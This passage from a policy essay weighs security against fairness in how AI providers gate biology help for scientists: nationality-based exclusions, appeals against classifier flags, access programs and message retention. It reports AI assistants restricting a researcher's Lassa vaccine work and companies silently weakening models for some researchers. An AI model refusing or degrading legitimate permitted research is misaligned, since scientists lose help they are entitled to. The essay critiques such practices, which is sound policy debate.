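Some signs are proxies for nationality. If nearly every scientist in a country works at a state university, receives state money and has to disguise her location to use a foreign model, a reviewer who notes all three learns little more than which country she is in. Citizenship is a worse criterion than location, because a scientist keeps it when she moves. VOI's *Anthropic Launches AI For Science Program* reports that Anthropic excluded citizens of Russia, China, North Korea, Iran and Syria from a program of free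 research credits, citing legal and export restrictions. If the rule is based on citizenship rather than residence, it would exclude an Iranian virologist working in Boston.

Such suspicion also affects people nobody has accused. Yu Xie and colleagues, in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities after several years of federal prosecutions over ties to China. About 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, but the loss to science would be serious even if the true share were much lower.

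### Security and fairness

There is a security case for considering a scientist's country and institution. Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which judges that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Those programs employ real scientists at real institutions. A scientist's honesty cannot clear her project if she does not know what it is for, as most of Biopreparat's staff did not. Her government may also be able to take her results without her consent. Assessing the institution can therefore make more sense than assessing the person.

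Defenders of these checks can add that refusing to sell someone a service is much milder than punishing them, so an AI company should need less evidence than a court, particularly if the alternative is a small chance of an epidemic. An epidemic would also be unfair, because it would probably kill the most people in countries with the weakest hospitals. A simple rule about countries may even be less arbitrary than letting each reviewer decide which foreigners look trustworthy.

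The fairness argument against such a rule is that it judges people by their nationality, which they did not choose and cannot change. The virologist who can explain her experiment has no way to answer a suspicion based on her nationality. Nationality is also weak evidence against most of the people the rule affects, since Anthropic's 30-day sweep found mostly ordinary civilian science.

The burden also falls heavily on scientists with the fewest resources. The Taiwanese virologist cannot apply for OpenAI's trusted access because the university has no budget for an institutional account, so the virologist pays for a personal one. The researcher with the Codex deadline points out that scientists in Brazil and elsewhere already have less computing power, software and laboratory material. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, only laboratories at American universities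 can use the academic route to that model, and others need a business agreement.

Some of these scientists work on diseases that richer countries rarely see. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* is a researcher's account of answering the Nigerian government's call for vaccines against Lassa fever, a viral disease endemic in Nigeria. ChatGPT and Claude restricted some of the help the researcher wanted, but DeepSeek, a Chinese model, helped complete a design that is now ready for laboratory evaluation. This is one person's report, and it does not establish that the vaccine will work or that the restricted details were harmless, but it raises the question of what the restriction achieved. In the BioTIER tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 usually answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts, although nobody graded those answers for accuracy.

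Both cases have merit, but they support different measures. The security case justifies withholding the most dangerous content from anyone the provider cannot check, and asking more of an institution when there is specific evidence against it. It does not justify judging a scientist by her nationality alone. If a provider may lawfully serve her, her nationality should at most prompt further questions, which an honest scientist should be able to answer well enough to get access.

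### Fair treatment with secret evidence

In 2004, an FBI agent filled in a form incorrectly and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the US no-fly list. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport in 2005, and the government would not tell her why she was on the list. She learned of the mistake only through a lawsuit that ended in 2014. If officials had been allowed to explain the decision to her, they could have found the error quickly.

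AI companies have a good reason not to explain exactly what triggered a flag, because attackers would learn what to avoid. The European Court of Human Rights faced a similar problem in *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009). It held that people detained on secret evidence must be told enough about the allegations to answer them, even if the sources stay secret. The same compromise would work for people who lose their accounts, although that is far less serious than losing one's liberty.

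The virologist's provider should first tell her that it has restricted her. The only strong reason to delay is that telling her might ruin an investigation, and any such delay should have an end date. mattsbiodefense says Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 at first applied to biology questions too, though other accounts mention only AI research.

She also needs a reason she can respond to, and "suspicious activity" is too vague. The provider could tell her that she had asked for help with experiments that might change which animals a virus infects, and that it could not confirm where she works. She could then reply with her committee's approval, and the provider would have revealed nothing about how the classifier works.

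Someone who understands virology should decide whether to close her account, and someone else should hear her appeal. If the evidence is too sensitive to show her, an outside specialist could examine it in confidence and argue her side, as security-cleared lawyers do in some British cases. The riskiest help can stay blocked in the meantime, so a dangerous customer gains little by appealing. Appeals would also take little staff time. In the earlier example, about 208 people remained under suspicion after the second review. If all of them appealed and each appeal took two hours, one reviewer would need about ten weeks.

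A suspension should expire on a fixed date unless a reviewer gives a reason to renew it. Otherwise, the provider can avoid admitting a mistake by never finishing the inquiry.

### What the companies offer now

Anthropic says users can see when Fable 5 switches to a weaker model, and OpenAI tells blocked researchers about trusted access in its warning. Both messages identify the subject but don't explain what was wrong with the question.

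Anthropic lets people appeal an account closure through a form, and OpenAI lets them appeal through its support team. These procedures are for all customers, and neither company is known to promise a reviewer who understands virology or an answer by a set date. Vetted customers have few additional rights. In its terms for trusted access, OpenAI does not promise suspended customers an explanation or an appeal. Applicants for GPT-Rosalind can track an institutional request online, and OpenAI tells anyone with questions about a decision to follow the instructions in the notice or contact support.

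The larger difference may be who can apply. OpenAI's biology programs are for organizations, while Anthropic says its verification program is for "life science professionals". The American doctoral student proposes that OpenAI verify individuals once a year, using a background check, proof of training and a publication record. DNA suppliers already make similar checks for about $14 each, so cost is not a convincing reason to refuse. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert makes the same complaint about AI research, arguing that Anthropic should have created a way for academics and nonprofit researchers to work without the safeguards.

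### Who may read a scientist's messages?

A reviewer needs context to treat the virologist fairly, which means keeping her messages and sometimes reading them. Scientists have good reasons to object, because their messages may contain unpublished results, patients' details or an unpatented molecule. The person reading them may also work for a competitor. mattsbiodefense relays a report by the health news site STAT that Anthropic plans to develop its own drugs. There is no sign that Anthropic has used customers' messages for this, but a small drug company might reasonably want more than an assurance that it won't.

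Anthropic's account of the five biology cases will not have calmed such worries. It describes in some detail what several scientists were planning, though it does not name them. It also presents as a benefit that AI companies can see research that "even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack" information about. A scientist with confidential data could quote that passage as the best argument against retention.

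Nobody can find a pattern in deleted messages, which is why the chikungunya platform used zero retention to hide its customers' work. Detecting a slow project spread over many innocent-looking requests does require keeping some records, but that doesn't show that staff need to read them routinely or keep them for years. Software can search a short rolling window of records, and a person can read only what it flags.

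Deleting everything might not protect the virologist either. If a classifier wrongly flags her and no messages remain, she cannot show what she asked. If strict retention rules or constant refusals drive her to another service, her work may be less private there. Anthropic says that some of the user conversations DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed into Claude included names, email addresses and company data.

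Scientists should at least know the privacy terms. Scientists approved to use GPT-Rosalind do not automatically get zero data retention, and the privacy arrangements for large businesses do not automatically cover university laboratories on the academic plan. A university virologist may therefore have less protection than a drug company doing similar work. Providers could narrow the gap by keeping reviewers separate from anyone who develops drugs, logging every time a person opens a customer's messages, and telling the customer afterward unless an investigation requires secrecy. Once a reviewer clears a scientist, the provider should delete the flag and the copied messages so that the next reviewer does not treat the mistaken flag as evidence.
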